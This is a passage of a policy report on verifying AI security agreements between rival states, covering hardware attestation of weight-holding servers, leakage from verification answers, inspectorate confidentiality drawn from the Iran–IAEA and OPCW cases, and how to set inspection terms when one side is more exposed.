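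The designs differ on where to examine the samples. Harack suggests a neutral data centre under joint supervision, while *A System Overview* would keep all confidential data, even when encrypted, at the developer's site. Keeping everything on site is safer for model weights, because a neutral data centre would give thieves another target.

### From measurement to a yes or no

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, claims that every machine holding its best model's weights runs an approved configuration. It has declared 40 such servers, but four of them secretly allow the weights to be copied with one approval instead of the required two.

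| Step | Measurement | What the rival learns | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a configuration | Neutral specialists examine its settings and record its hashes | That the specialists approved it | The specialists did not miss a weakness |
| Seal the list of servers | Larch hashes the list together with a secret random number | One hash, which reveals no names or locations | No server is missing |
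| Attest | Each server's chip signs hashes of its software and settings | Nothing, because the results stay on site | The chips are sound and the hashes cover the approval rule |
| Compare | An agreed program checks all 40 results | "Yes" or "unverified" | Nobody has altered the program |

If the assumptions hold, the check finds all four faulty servers, whereas inspectors who opened ten at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one. The check would also catch a single faulty server, which random inspection would probably miss. But it can only show that the servers match the approved configuration, so if the specialists approved a configuration with a security flaw, all 40 servers would pass with that flaw.

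An attestation also describes a machine at one moment, often when it starts, so the measurements have to include settings that staff can change later. If Larch used the weaker rule 5% of the time, one check at a random moment would have a 5% chance of detecting this. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 independent checks.

Larch could strengthen the claim by encrypting the stored weights and releasing the key only to machines with an approved attestation. A stolen encrypted copy would be useless without the key, although any older unencrypted copy would still work. Irregular and Anthropic have published design principles for running a model whose weights are protected in this general way.

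### What repeated answers give away

Daley warns that the short answers, taken together, could reveal patterns of outages, and so how reliable a country's computing is, as well as the timing of experiments. *FlashProve-Next* would publish its outages, which may be harmless for a commercial service but less so for a state's most important data centre.

Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured leakage in six limited verification tasks and demonstrated a way to reduce it. This shows that engineers can test for leakage instead of promising to avoid it. Daley does not think it shows that sensitive information could be filtered out across a whole agreement with a hostile state, because that state could repeat its questions.

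The information in Larch's answers can be measured in bits, and a more surprising answer carries more of them. If the rival expects a yes on 99% of days, a yes carries about 0.01 bits and a no about 6.6. The average is 0.08 bits a day, or roughly 30 a year. If Larch instead reported its number of servers each day, anywhere from 1 to 1,024, the reports could carry up to 10 bits a day and would show when it was expanding. If Larch gave a single yes or no each quarter, it could reveal at most four bits a year, however often it ran the check on site.

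The number of bits does not measure harm, however. Most of the yearly total comes from the rare "no" answers, which are also the most useful to a thief. Quarterly reporting gives Larch time to repair a fault before disclosing it, but it can leave the rival unaware of a serious lapse for up to three months.

### What the tools cannot check

An approved configuration does not show whether administrators are loyal or guards are awake. *A System Overview* treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, because someone who can reach the equipment may be able to change it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms suggests whistleblower programmes as an additional source of evidence. These might reveal staff misconduct that logs miss, but only if employees are willing to report it.

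An undeclared copy of the weights is the hardest gap to close. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that if a state actively hides its facilities, others cannot rule out a concealed one with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. A copy of the weights is easier to hide because it needs only a storage device. Attestation does not cover a device that Larch left off its list, and devices on the network cables cannot detect a drive that somebody carries out.

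These gaps limit how much even a perfect tool can add. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, outside monitoring had a 0.3 chance of detecting a lapse, and a check that leaked nothing had to raise this to 0.57 for a deal to work. Suppose a configuration check finds every lapse involving declared machines and none involving people or hidden copies. If half of the lapses that outside monitoring misses involve declared machines, total detection rises to 0.65, but if only a third do, it rises to 0.53, which is too low for a deal.

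### What is ready now

Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from both the United States and China, distinguish three approaches. The table sorts the main tools by approach. Both the sorting and the judgements of readiness are estimates.

| Approach | Usable in December 2026 | Still missing between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Human inspections, and joint review of a small program | Inspectors who cannot remember what they saw |
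| Proof | Attestations from commercial chips, and zero-knowledge proofs about short lists | Chips that both states trust to supply the data |
| Infrastructure | Cameras, seals and simple sensors | A working, tested version of the network devices |

Oversight is the most mature approach but usually reveals the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection and chip registries highly for a treaty because they resemble what the IAEA already does. Proofs reveal much less, but a valid proof about false data is worthless. Purpose-built infrastructure could supply better data, though in June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues were still estimating the work needed for a demonstration device, which they put at a few months for a small team of engineers. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that, with serious effort, states could verify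 rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

Allied governments or cooperating companies could use attestations and enclaves for a configuration check today. The United States and China could not yet rely on them to protect weights or expose cheating at SL5, the level meant to withstand each other's intelligence services. The two countries could start by building a barrier together and installing it in a mock data centre with no real weights. Each side's specialists could then try to make it leak or falsely report a pass, without either country having to expose a working site.

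## Keeping findings secret after the visit: Iran and the IAEA

Even if inspectors report only a yes-or-no answer, they still hold the notes, test logs and lists of people behind it after they leave. The inspected side has to trust them to guard this material for years. Iran has accused the IAEA of betraying that trust since at least 2011, and repeated the charge in November 2026. No public evidence shows that the agency secretly gave an attacker a scientist's name or a site plan, but Iran has cited its security as a reason for keeping inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites.

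### What the agency holds

The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its model agreement of 1972 and a stricter protocol of 1997 both appear in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and how its plants are designed. Under the protocol, it also supplies a map of each site, describes what every building is for and outlines its nuclear fuel plans for the next ten years. Inspectors also collect measurements, samples, camera recordings and the names of people they have interviewed. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but never brought it into force.

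The 1972 agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are staff who need the information for their work and the agency's Board of Governors, which may receive specific details when the work requires it. The board has 35 member states, including the United States. The agency's reports to the board are confidential, but journalists often see them. Reuters had seen the November 2026 report on Iran before the board met to discuss it, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). A government planning an attack could therefore learn something useful from the agency even if nobody stole its files.

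Other rules limit what the agency collects. It may ask only for the minimum it needs, and a state can have inspectors study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, so the documents never go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. American companies can ask the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, for this treatment, but they must identify the document and fully explain their reasons. The 1997 protocol also requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with rules on staff employment and suspected breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the same subjects in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

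The IAEA's *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* warns that sensitive information about nuclear sites may help anyone planning a malicious act. The agency's safeguards files mostly record where material is and what each building does. An AI inspectorate's files would be more dangerous to lose because they would describe the developers' defences.

### The killings of 2010 to 2012

Iran's charges combine four questions: whether the IAEA held the information, whether it leaked, whether attackers used it, and whether they could have got it elsewhere.

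In January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed the physicist Masoud Ali Mohammadi in Tehran. That November, bombers killed Majid Shahriari and wounded another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi. Two gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten in July 2011.

Iran complained formally in November 2011, after the IAEA issued a report on the country's suspected weapons research. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the agency, wrote to its director general, Yukiya Amano, that publishing scientists' names had made them targets for assassination. He argued that publishing the names broke the safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists*. The Jewish Chronicle reported that he also reserved Iran's right to seek damages, and that much of the report had leaked to Western media before its release.

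According to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011), the agency's report named one scientist and referred to researchers at three universities without naming them. The scientist was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the UN Security Council had already put on a public sanctions list in 2007. The same list named Abbasi. The attacks of 2010 and July 2011 came before the report, so its publication cannot have caused them.

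Iran made a more specific charge after a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012. Its deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. An IAEA spokeswoman replied that the agency had not released his name and added, "We do not know him", according to Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*. Iran's foreign ministry went further, alleging that people posing as inspectors had given scientists' names to terrorists, according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, as quoted by the blog emptywheel.

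The spokeswoman's answer was stronger than an ordinary denial, because the agency could not leak a name it did not have. But an inspector might have met Ahmadi Roshan at Natanz without headquarters recording it, though such a meeting would not show that the inspector told anyone about him. Habib also weakened his own case by suggesting, as RFE/RL reported, that the killers might have used the Security Council's sanctions list as well as IAEA interviews.

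Most outside observers attribute the killings to Israel, which has its own spies in Iran. A former senior intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that the Israelis would "just smile" when asked. In May 2012 Iran hanged Majid Jamali Fashi for killing Ali Mohammadi, after he confessed on television to working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. If the confession was true, Iran had found a source other than the inspectors. But Iranian confessions are weak evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, who also confessed on television to taking part in the killings, later told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him.

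### The power cut at Fordo

By September 2012 Abbasi had recovered and was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He told the IAEA's annual conference that explosives had cut the power lines between Qom and the underground enrichment plant at Fordo on 17 August. Early the next morning, he said, an inspector had asked to visit unannounced. "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" he asked, according to DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012). He also suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency.

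Outsiders have not verified the explosion, and the agency's 30 August report mentioned no damage, as USIP's *IAEA Presses Iran on Nuclear Program* notes. Even if it happened, a saboteur did not need an inspector's help to find power lines running across open country. A more serious possibility is that an inspector reported whether the plant lost power, but Abbasi's only evidence was the timing.

Such coincidences are common. Suppose inspectors visit a plant on one random day each week. Any incident then has a one in seven chance of being followed by a visit the next day. Over ten incidents unrelated to the inspectors, the chance of this happening at least once is 79%.

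### From Fakhrizadeh to the attacks of June 2025

In November 2020, attackers killed Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. The New York Times later reported that Israel had used a remote-controlled machine gun. Iranian lawmakers linked the killing to inspections, and within a week parliament voted for a law restricting them.

The agency had published Fakhrizadeh's name and role. It had also asked to interview him, but Iran had refused, as the 2007 sanctions list recorded. His killers needed to know when he would travel along a particular road, and there is no sign that the agency ever knew that. Israel certainly had other sources. In January 2018 its agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed the documents that April, he told viewers to remember Fakhrizadeh's name.

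After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iranian officials said they were investigating whether the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, called the idea absurd. Under a temporary arrangement, Iran had kept the cameras' recordings since February, so the agency did not have the footage. This arrangement made the charge less plausible but did not prevent it.

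In June 2025 Iranian news agencies published documents that they said Iranian intelligence had taken from Israel. The agencies said the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists whom Israel later killed, and that Grossi had worked closely with Israeli officials. If genuine, the documents would be the best evidence Iran has produced. But nobody independent appears to have authenticated them, and Iranian intelligence chose which ones to release. Contact between Grossi and Israeli diplomats would also prove little, because Israel is a member of the IAEA.

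Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordo and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The agency held designs and inventories for these sites, and members of its board had received reports about them. But Western intelligence services knew about Fordo before the inspectors did, and their governments exposed it in 2009.

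There is also evidence that Israel found people in other ways. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Israel had tracked senior Iranians through their bodyguards' phones. The same month, Iran hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, an employee of its nuclear organisation, for giving Mossad information about a scientist killed in June. His conviction has the same weakness as the earlier confessions, but Iran's courts again blamed an insider.

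| Iran's charge | Did the agency hold the information? | Did it leak? | Did attackers use it? | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, 2010–2012 | One published name; it denied knowing Ahmadi Roshan | The 2011 report reached the press early; nothing else shown | Not shown | UN sanctions list, Israeli agents |
| Fordo power lines, 2012 | The plant's design | Not shown | Not shown; the explosion is unverified | Satellites, local agents |
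| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | His name and role; no sign that it knew his movements | It had published his name | Not shown | UN sanctions list, stolen archive, Israeli surveillance |
| Karaj workshop, 2021 | No, the recordings were in Iran | Not shown | Not shown | Local agents |
| Scientists' names, published documents of 2025 | Probably some of them | Only if the documents are genuine and complete | Not shown | Stolen archive, Iranian insiders |
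| Attacks on nuclear sites, 2025 | Yes | No secret leak shown, but board members received reports | Possible | Satellites, stolen archive, Iranian insiders |

The last row is the hardest to dismiss. The United States received the board's reports and then bombed sites they covered, and its planners probably took the reports into account. That would still differ from what Iran alleges, because the agency's rules allow it to inform the board.

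### The position in December 2026

In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited its security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua. Israel and the United States began another offensive on 28 February 2026. In June an Iranian spokesman said that work with the agency would continue under the existing framework but with no new commitments, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). That month Grossi called Iran's complaint that he had not condemned the attacks a "political reaction", according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı, İran'ın kendisine yönelttiği eleştirileri "siyasi bir tepki" olarak nitelendirdi* (2026).

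In August Mohammad Eslami, who now heads Iran's nuclear organisation, demanded an agreed protocol for wartime inspections before anyone could visit the damaged sites (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that in early November he accused Grossi of becoming "one of our enemies" and passing them information, and that the IAEA did not immediately respond. Anadolu's *İran* adds that he called Grossi's alleged conduct an abuse of international organisations' powers.

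If Eslami meant new information about the bombed sites, it is hard to see where Grossi would have got it, because inspectors have not entered them since June 2025. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to let inspectors return. Grossi told the board the same day that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said the agency had no inspectors in the country (Press TV, 2026, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*).

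Eslami has said that Iran would readmit inspectors everywhere, as before the war, and that it suspended inspections for wartime security, not secrecy. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), he also insists that the agency condemn the attacks first. That condition is political, but the security argument has some merit. An inspection of a bombed plant would show what had survived, which a government considering another strike would want to know. The information could reach such a government without a leak, because the agency would report to a board on which the United States sits.

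Iran also has reasons to exaggerate. Blaming inspectors distracts from its own failure to catch spies, and keeping inspectors out hides its stock of highly enriched uranium. Some of that uranium is close to weapons grade, and the agency can no longer account for it.

### Why an unproved charge still does damage

An inspected state that suffers an attack usually cannot tell where the attacker got its information. An intelligence service with a source inside an inspectorate will hide that source, perhaps by making the attack look like the result of satellite photographs or intercepted calls. If the inspectorate investigates its staff and finds nothing, that may mean only that the spy was careful. Neither side can settle the question, so people keep the beliefs they held before the attack.

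American intelligence used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. That abuse makes similar charges against other inspectorates easier to believe, and none of them can dismiss the possibility as far-fetched.

Suspicion also makes the information that inspectors receive less reliable. In September 2012 Abbasi told the newspaper al-Hayat that Iran had sometimes given the agency false information to mislead foreign intelligence services. A developer that expects its rival to read the inspectorate's files would also be tempted to give false information. If it did, the inspectorate's files would be unreliable as well as risky to keep, and the other government might treat an attempt to mislead spies as a breach of the agreement.

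An agreement cannot remove the suspicion completely, but it can make fewer accusations plausible by limiting the information inspectors receive. An inspectorate that never received a piece of information can answer an accusation of leaking it much more convincingly than one that promises it kept the information safe.

### Break-ins at the inspectorate

Even if an inspectorate's staff are honest, outsiders can steal its files. In April 2018 the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. On 13 April they parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. In the boot was equipment for breaking into the headquarters' wireless network. Dutch military intelligence intervened, seized the equipment and expelled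 the men the same day. The Dutch government published its evidence in October. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

This evidence is far stronger than anything Iran has produced, because the Dutch authorities caught the men with their equipment. They intervened before the men got in, so the case is not evidence that the OPCW lost any secrets, but it shows how much an inspectorate depends on its host country's counterintelligence service. The Dutch also said that the men had planned to travel on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Spies can target whichever place holding an inspectorate's secrets is least protected.

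Other inspectorates have suffered actual losses:

- In 2016 hackers published athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers. The agency said that some of the published material did not match its records, so a leak may also contain altered findings.
- In 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA. The details came from an old server that the agency had already taken out of use.
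- Iran itself obtained confidential IAEA documents in the early 2000s. Copies turned up in the archive that Israel stole, and in June 2025 Grossi told the board there was conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed them.

The last case supports part of Iran's argument. If Iran could obtain the agency's secrets, Israel or the United States might have done so too, though the case does not show that either did.

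### Custody rules for an AI inspection

These cases suggest that an inspectorate should leave its detailed records of an AI developer's security at the developer's site, in a locked room or on an isolated computer that both sides have sealed. The developer already knows everything in them, so keeping them there creates no new target. The IAEA's rule on sensitive designs is a precedent for this arrangement.

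The IAEA's cameras in Iran show the risk in this arrangement. Iran was supposed to keep the recordings until it reached a deal with the United States, but it never reached one, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The agency could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. An AI agreement should therefore let inspectors take away a hash of each record, which would expose any later change. If the developer destroys a record early or refuses to let the inspectors reopen it, the claim should be treated as "unverified".

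| Record | Where it stays | Who may read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' notes and raw test logs | Developer's site, under both sides' seals | The inspection team, with a host official present | After the next visit |
| Details of weaknesses | Developer's site | The developer and the testers | The testers' copy goes after a successful retest |
| List linking staff codes to names | Developer's site | The developer only | When the developer no longer needs it |
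| Verdict on each claim | Inspectorate and both governments | Named officials | When the agreement ends |
| Log of who opened each record | One copy for the developer, one for the inspectorate | The developer, the inspectorate's security staff and any investigators | A year after the record itself |

The deletion dates are suggestions. Inspectors sometimes need an old record to check whether the developer has repaired a fault, so deleting everything at the end of a visit would weaken the next inspection. A side that reports a suspected leak should be able to stop the deletion of records that might help explain it.

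The risk of losing a secret file grows with both the number of people who can read it and the time it is stored. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance each year of leaking the file or losing it to a thief, independently of the others. With 40 readers over five years, the chance of at least one loss is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With five readers and deletion after a year, it is about 5%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows why a file may not stay safe for long even if each reader is unlikely to leak or lose it.

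The developer and the inspectorate should both be able to read the access log, but neither should be able to edit it alone. A log narrows the list of suspects, but it cannot show what somebody memorised or photographed from a screen.

Marked copies help trace leaks. The inspectorate can vary the wording of a report in ten places, with two versions of each phrase, which gives 1,024 distinct copies. If 40 people have received one and a newspaper prints a passage containing three of the ten phrases, about five of them will have received a matching copy. A careful leaker can avoid being traced by paraphrasing, and two readers who compare their copies can find the differences. The variations should never affect the verdict, or the two governments could argue about different findings.

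The developer could also place a false but harmless detail in a record, such as a room number that does not exist. If a rival's agents later asked about that room, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the record had leaked. Unlike Iran, which gave no notice of its false statements, the developer should first lodge a sealed note about the detail with the head of the inspectorate, so that nobody mistakes the detail for an attempt to deceive inspectors.

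Staff names need the strictest rule, because a developer cannot change them after a leak. Inspectors should record a code such as "administrator 7" instead of a name and reuse it on later visits, so that they can tell whether the same person is still responsible. They will still see faces, and some will hear names, but if a foreign intelligence service later approaches administrator 7, the inspectorate can at least show that its files did not identify that person.

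The agreement should also specify what happens when a government suspects a leak. Investigators acceptable to both sides could try to answer the same four questions using the access logs, the marked copies and any evidence from the developer. The developer could postpone visits during the investigation, but only for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. Without a limit, an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove could halt inspections indefinitely. If the investigators reached no conclusion, visits would resume, but fewer people would read the findings and inspectors would record less information.

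## Setting fair terms when one side can exploit findings better

Custody rules that treat both governments alike can still leave one of them much more exposed. Each side's exposure depends partly on how much its developers have that is worth stealing, how skilled the other state is at intrusion, what that state could already learn from public sources, and how quickly the developers can fix weaknesses that inspectors have seen.

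### A deal that fails on equal terms

Suppose countries A and B each value assurance about the other's security at 3. A's models are worth 100, and admitting B's inspectors raises the chance of theft by 2 percentage points, so A's expected loss is 2. B's models are worth 60, but A is better at intrusion, and its inspectors raise the chance of theft by 8 points. B refuses because its expected loss is 4.8, which is more than the assurance is worth to it.

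The table compares these terms with three alternatives. All the figures are invented.

| Terms | A's assurance minus its loss | B's assurance minus its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for both | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 4.8 = −1.8 |
| Half access for A, full access for B | 2.2 − 2 = +0.2 | 3 − 2.4 = +0.6 |
| Half access for both | 2.2 − 1 = +1.2 | 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 |
| Full access for both, with B repairing faster | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 2.4 = +0.6 |

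With full access, the two sides together lose 0.8, so A could not pay B enough to agree and still gain. Halving A's access makes the deal worthwhile for both, because it halves B's loss but cuts A's assurance by only about a quarter, assuming A's inspectors drop their least informative checks. Halving both sides' access is not enough by itself, because B then also loses some of its own assurance.

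The last row applies if B's risk is higher because it repairs weaknesses slowly. If a weakness adds 0.2 points of risk for each day it stays open, a developer that repairs it in 10 days faces 2 extra points and one that takes 40 days faces 8. If B cut its repair time to 20 days, it could accept full access, and A would lose no assurance. Negotiators should therefore find out why B is more exposed before they cut A's access. Faster repairs would not help if the main danger were that inspectors had learned the building's layout.

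Repairing faults quickly matters more as AI gets better at turning known faults into attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Equal visits to biological weapons sites

In the early 1990s the United States and Britain exchanged visits with the Soviet Union, and then Russia, over a suspected Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in the secret Soviet programme, had defected to Britain in late 1989. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC.

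The Western governments wanted access to any site they suspected, as in a challenge inspection. In 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, invited them to visit Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that carried out weapons research, and at first attached no conditions. By the end of the year Soviet officials expected visits in return. Kelly thought the prospect of these visits probably helped them persuade the directors of secret laboratories to let foreigners in.

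The American and British team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw derelict equipment from a weapons programme the United States had ended in 1969, and the Soviet side claimed the Americans had mothballed their capability. Kelly saw this claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

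In September 1992 the three governments formalized the visits in a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site, and the visits were to take place in batches of four. But the governments never settled whether Russia would receive as many visits as the United States and Britain combined, or whether all three would receive the same number. British ministers also gave different figures for the number of Russian sites visited. One gave it as five in Hansard (1994), and another gave it as four in Hansard (1999). The higher figure apparently included an official Russian inquiry that Western experts had observed.

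The limit of four also led to arguments about what counted as a site. Plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see, but Russia would open those organisations only if the visitors gave up other sites. The teams still found aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and large production areas in reinforced buildings. The visits supported Western intelligence about Soviet violations after 1975, but Kelly conceded that they had produced no "smoking gun".

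Russian inspectors made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose two Pfizer sites, as well as an American animal-disease laboratory and a British company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops. At one Pfizer site, in Vigo, Indiana, they found the remains of an anthrax plant from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

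Kelly doubted that the visits had put any commercial secrets at risk. Even so, the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the whole convention. An AI developer that felt its government had forced it to admit a rival's officials could similarly hinder later agreements.

Reciprocity kept the visits going, since the Soviets might otherwise have stopped them. But it also let them respond to awkward findings with accusations of their own. Inspectors at an AI developer could easily make such accusations, because they would nearly always find some weakness. Both governments should therefore name the sites and claims they want to check before the first visit, so that neither can choose a target in retaliation.

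The last meeting took place in October 1995. Russia had never opened its military sites, and its account of the old programme fell well short of what the other two governments expected. They also could not agree on access to sites in other countries, and their leaders had other business with Russia to attend to. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state, who did not reply. Kelly's account is detailed, but it leaves out much of the Russian view because he was a British official and the teams' reports were still secret when he wrote it.

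The technical talks sometimes went better than the political ones. In an account published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), the American colonel David Franz recalled October 1994 negotiations in Moscow over how many laboratories each side could visit and what it could cover up. The lead American negotiator sent Franz and a Russian colonel to another room to settle one passage because it was "only science". Both were scientists, and they finished in about 20 minutes, while their colleagues were still arguing over things like who would sit with the sun in their eyes. American and Chinese engineers might agree on a test procedure just as quickly, but their governments would still have to decide how many tests each side could run.

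### Comparing the United States and China

The United States probably resembles A in some ways, since its developers have the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag for open-weight models in 2026 at four months. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

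A gap of about three months limits what a thief would gain from an American model that is already in public use. An unreleased model could be worth much more to a thief, and comparisons of public models do not cover it. The gap can also change quickly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored higher than three leading American models on one index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Negotiators who based the terms on one month's ranking might have to revise them before the first inspection.

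China's habit of publishing models makes a bigger difference. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so that version has no weights left to steal. If publication cut the value of B's remaining secrets from 60 to 20, B would lose only 1.6 by giving A full access and could accept equal terms. But A would also gain less from inspecting, because it has no reason to check how well B protects weights that anyone can download.

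Moonshot may still have something to protect. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. If it kept an earlier version with that ability intact, both countries would have reason to want it well guarded. Moonshot also has its training methods and next model to protect. An agreement should therefore cover named unpublished models and end the inspection of each one when its developer releases the weights.

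Inspections of weight security also cannot protect everything of value in a model, because competitors can train on the model without stealing its weights. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts did not think this was the only explanation for the companies' progress.

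The evidence on skill at intrusion is weaker, because most of it concerns AI models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

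These results suggest that American agencies could get more help from AI than Chinese ones, if both used models like those tested. They do not show which country's intelligence services are better at stealing secrets, because that also depends on experienced staff, human sources and access gained in earlier operations, which outsiders cannot measure reliably. China might face greater danger from American software tools while the United States faces greater danger from Chinese recruitment of staff.

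Each government should therefore work out how wrong its estimates can be before a deal stops being worthwhile. In the example, B can accept equal terms if A's inspectors add less than 5 points of risk, and A can accept them if B's inspectors add less than 3. In negotiations, each government has an incentive to exaggerate the other's skill at exploiting findings, because that skill is an argument for giving the other less access.

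### How a stronger model can change the balance

Two governments' relative ability to exploit inspection findings can change after they sign an agreement. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

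One government may therefore know for a time about a weakness in cryptography that developers in other countries still rely on. The usual advice that a developer can safely publish its encryption methods depends on both sides knowing about the same weaknesses. If B tells A's inspectors which method protects its stored weights, and A later learns how to defeat that method, the once harmless detail becomes useful for stealing the weights, and B might not know that the method is no longer safe.

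Suppose that after such a discovery, giving A full access adds 12 points to B's risk instead of 8. Even with half access, B now loses 3.6 from A's inspections, so a deal that would have left B 0.6 better off leaves it 0.6 worse off. B would have to cut A's access to about 42% to break even.

The statement is not evidence that the United States has used the weaknesses against anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, and their warning also helps foreign defenders. But defenders need time to act on it. The two companies had expected to need several years to move their own systems to newer encryption and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Developers that learned of the danger later may need longer.

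An inspection agreement would rely on cryptography for its signed attestations and sealed records. Both sides should use the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect those standards, but China may want to test them for itself, since an American agency published them. A developer should not have to tell inspectors where it still uses older encryption.

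### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps the more exposed side, B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal quotas | A runs fewer checks than B | The two sides may disagree about what counts as a check |
| Staged access | A starts with narrow checks and gets more later | B may stall to keep A at the first stage |
| Simultaneous visits | A cannot inspect first and then turn B away | B is still more exposed than A |
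| Third-party inspectors for one side | Neutral staff inspect B, so A learns less | A must rely on others while B's own officials enter its sites |
| Right to suspend | B can stop visits when A becomes a better thief | B cannot take back what A has already learned |

Unequal quotas would work better for checks than for visits. The first visit reveals most of a building's layout, so cutting two visits to one probably would not halve B's loss. The agreement should also define each check precisely, to avoid the kind of argument the Russians and their visitors had about neighbouring plants.

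With staged access, A's inspectors might start by testing a single approval rule and be allowed to run more checks as B's repairs got faster. B's repair speed would then control how soon A got more access, so each stage needs a deadline as well as a condition. If B missed the deadline, A could reduce B's access to match.

Simultaneous visits mainly help prevent broken promises. In the biological visits, the two sides took turns, and the Soviet visits to America came almost a year after the first Western visits. If both teams enter on the same day, each government decides how to behave while its own developer is exposed. But simultaneous visits would not make the original deal acceptable to B, which would still lose 1.8.

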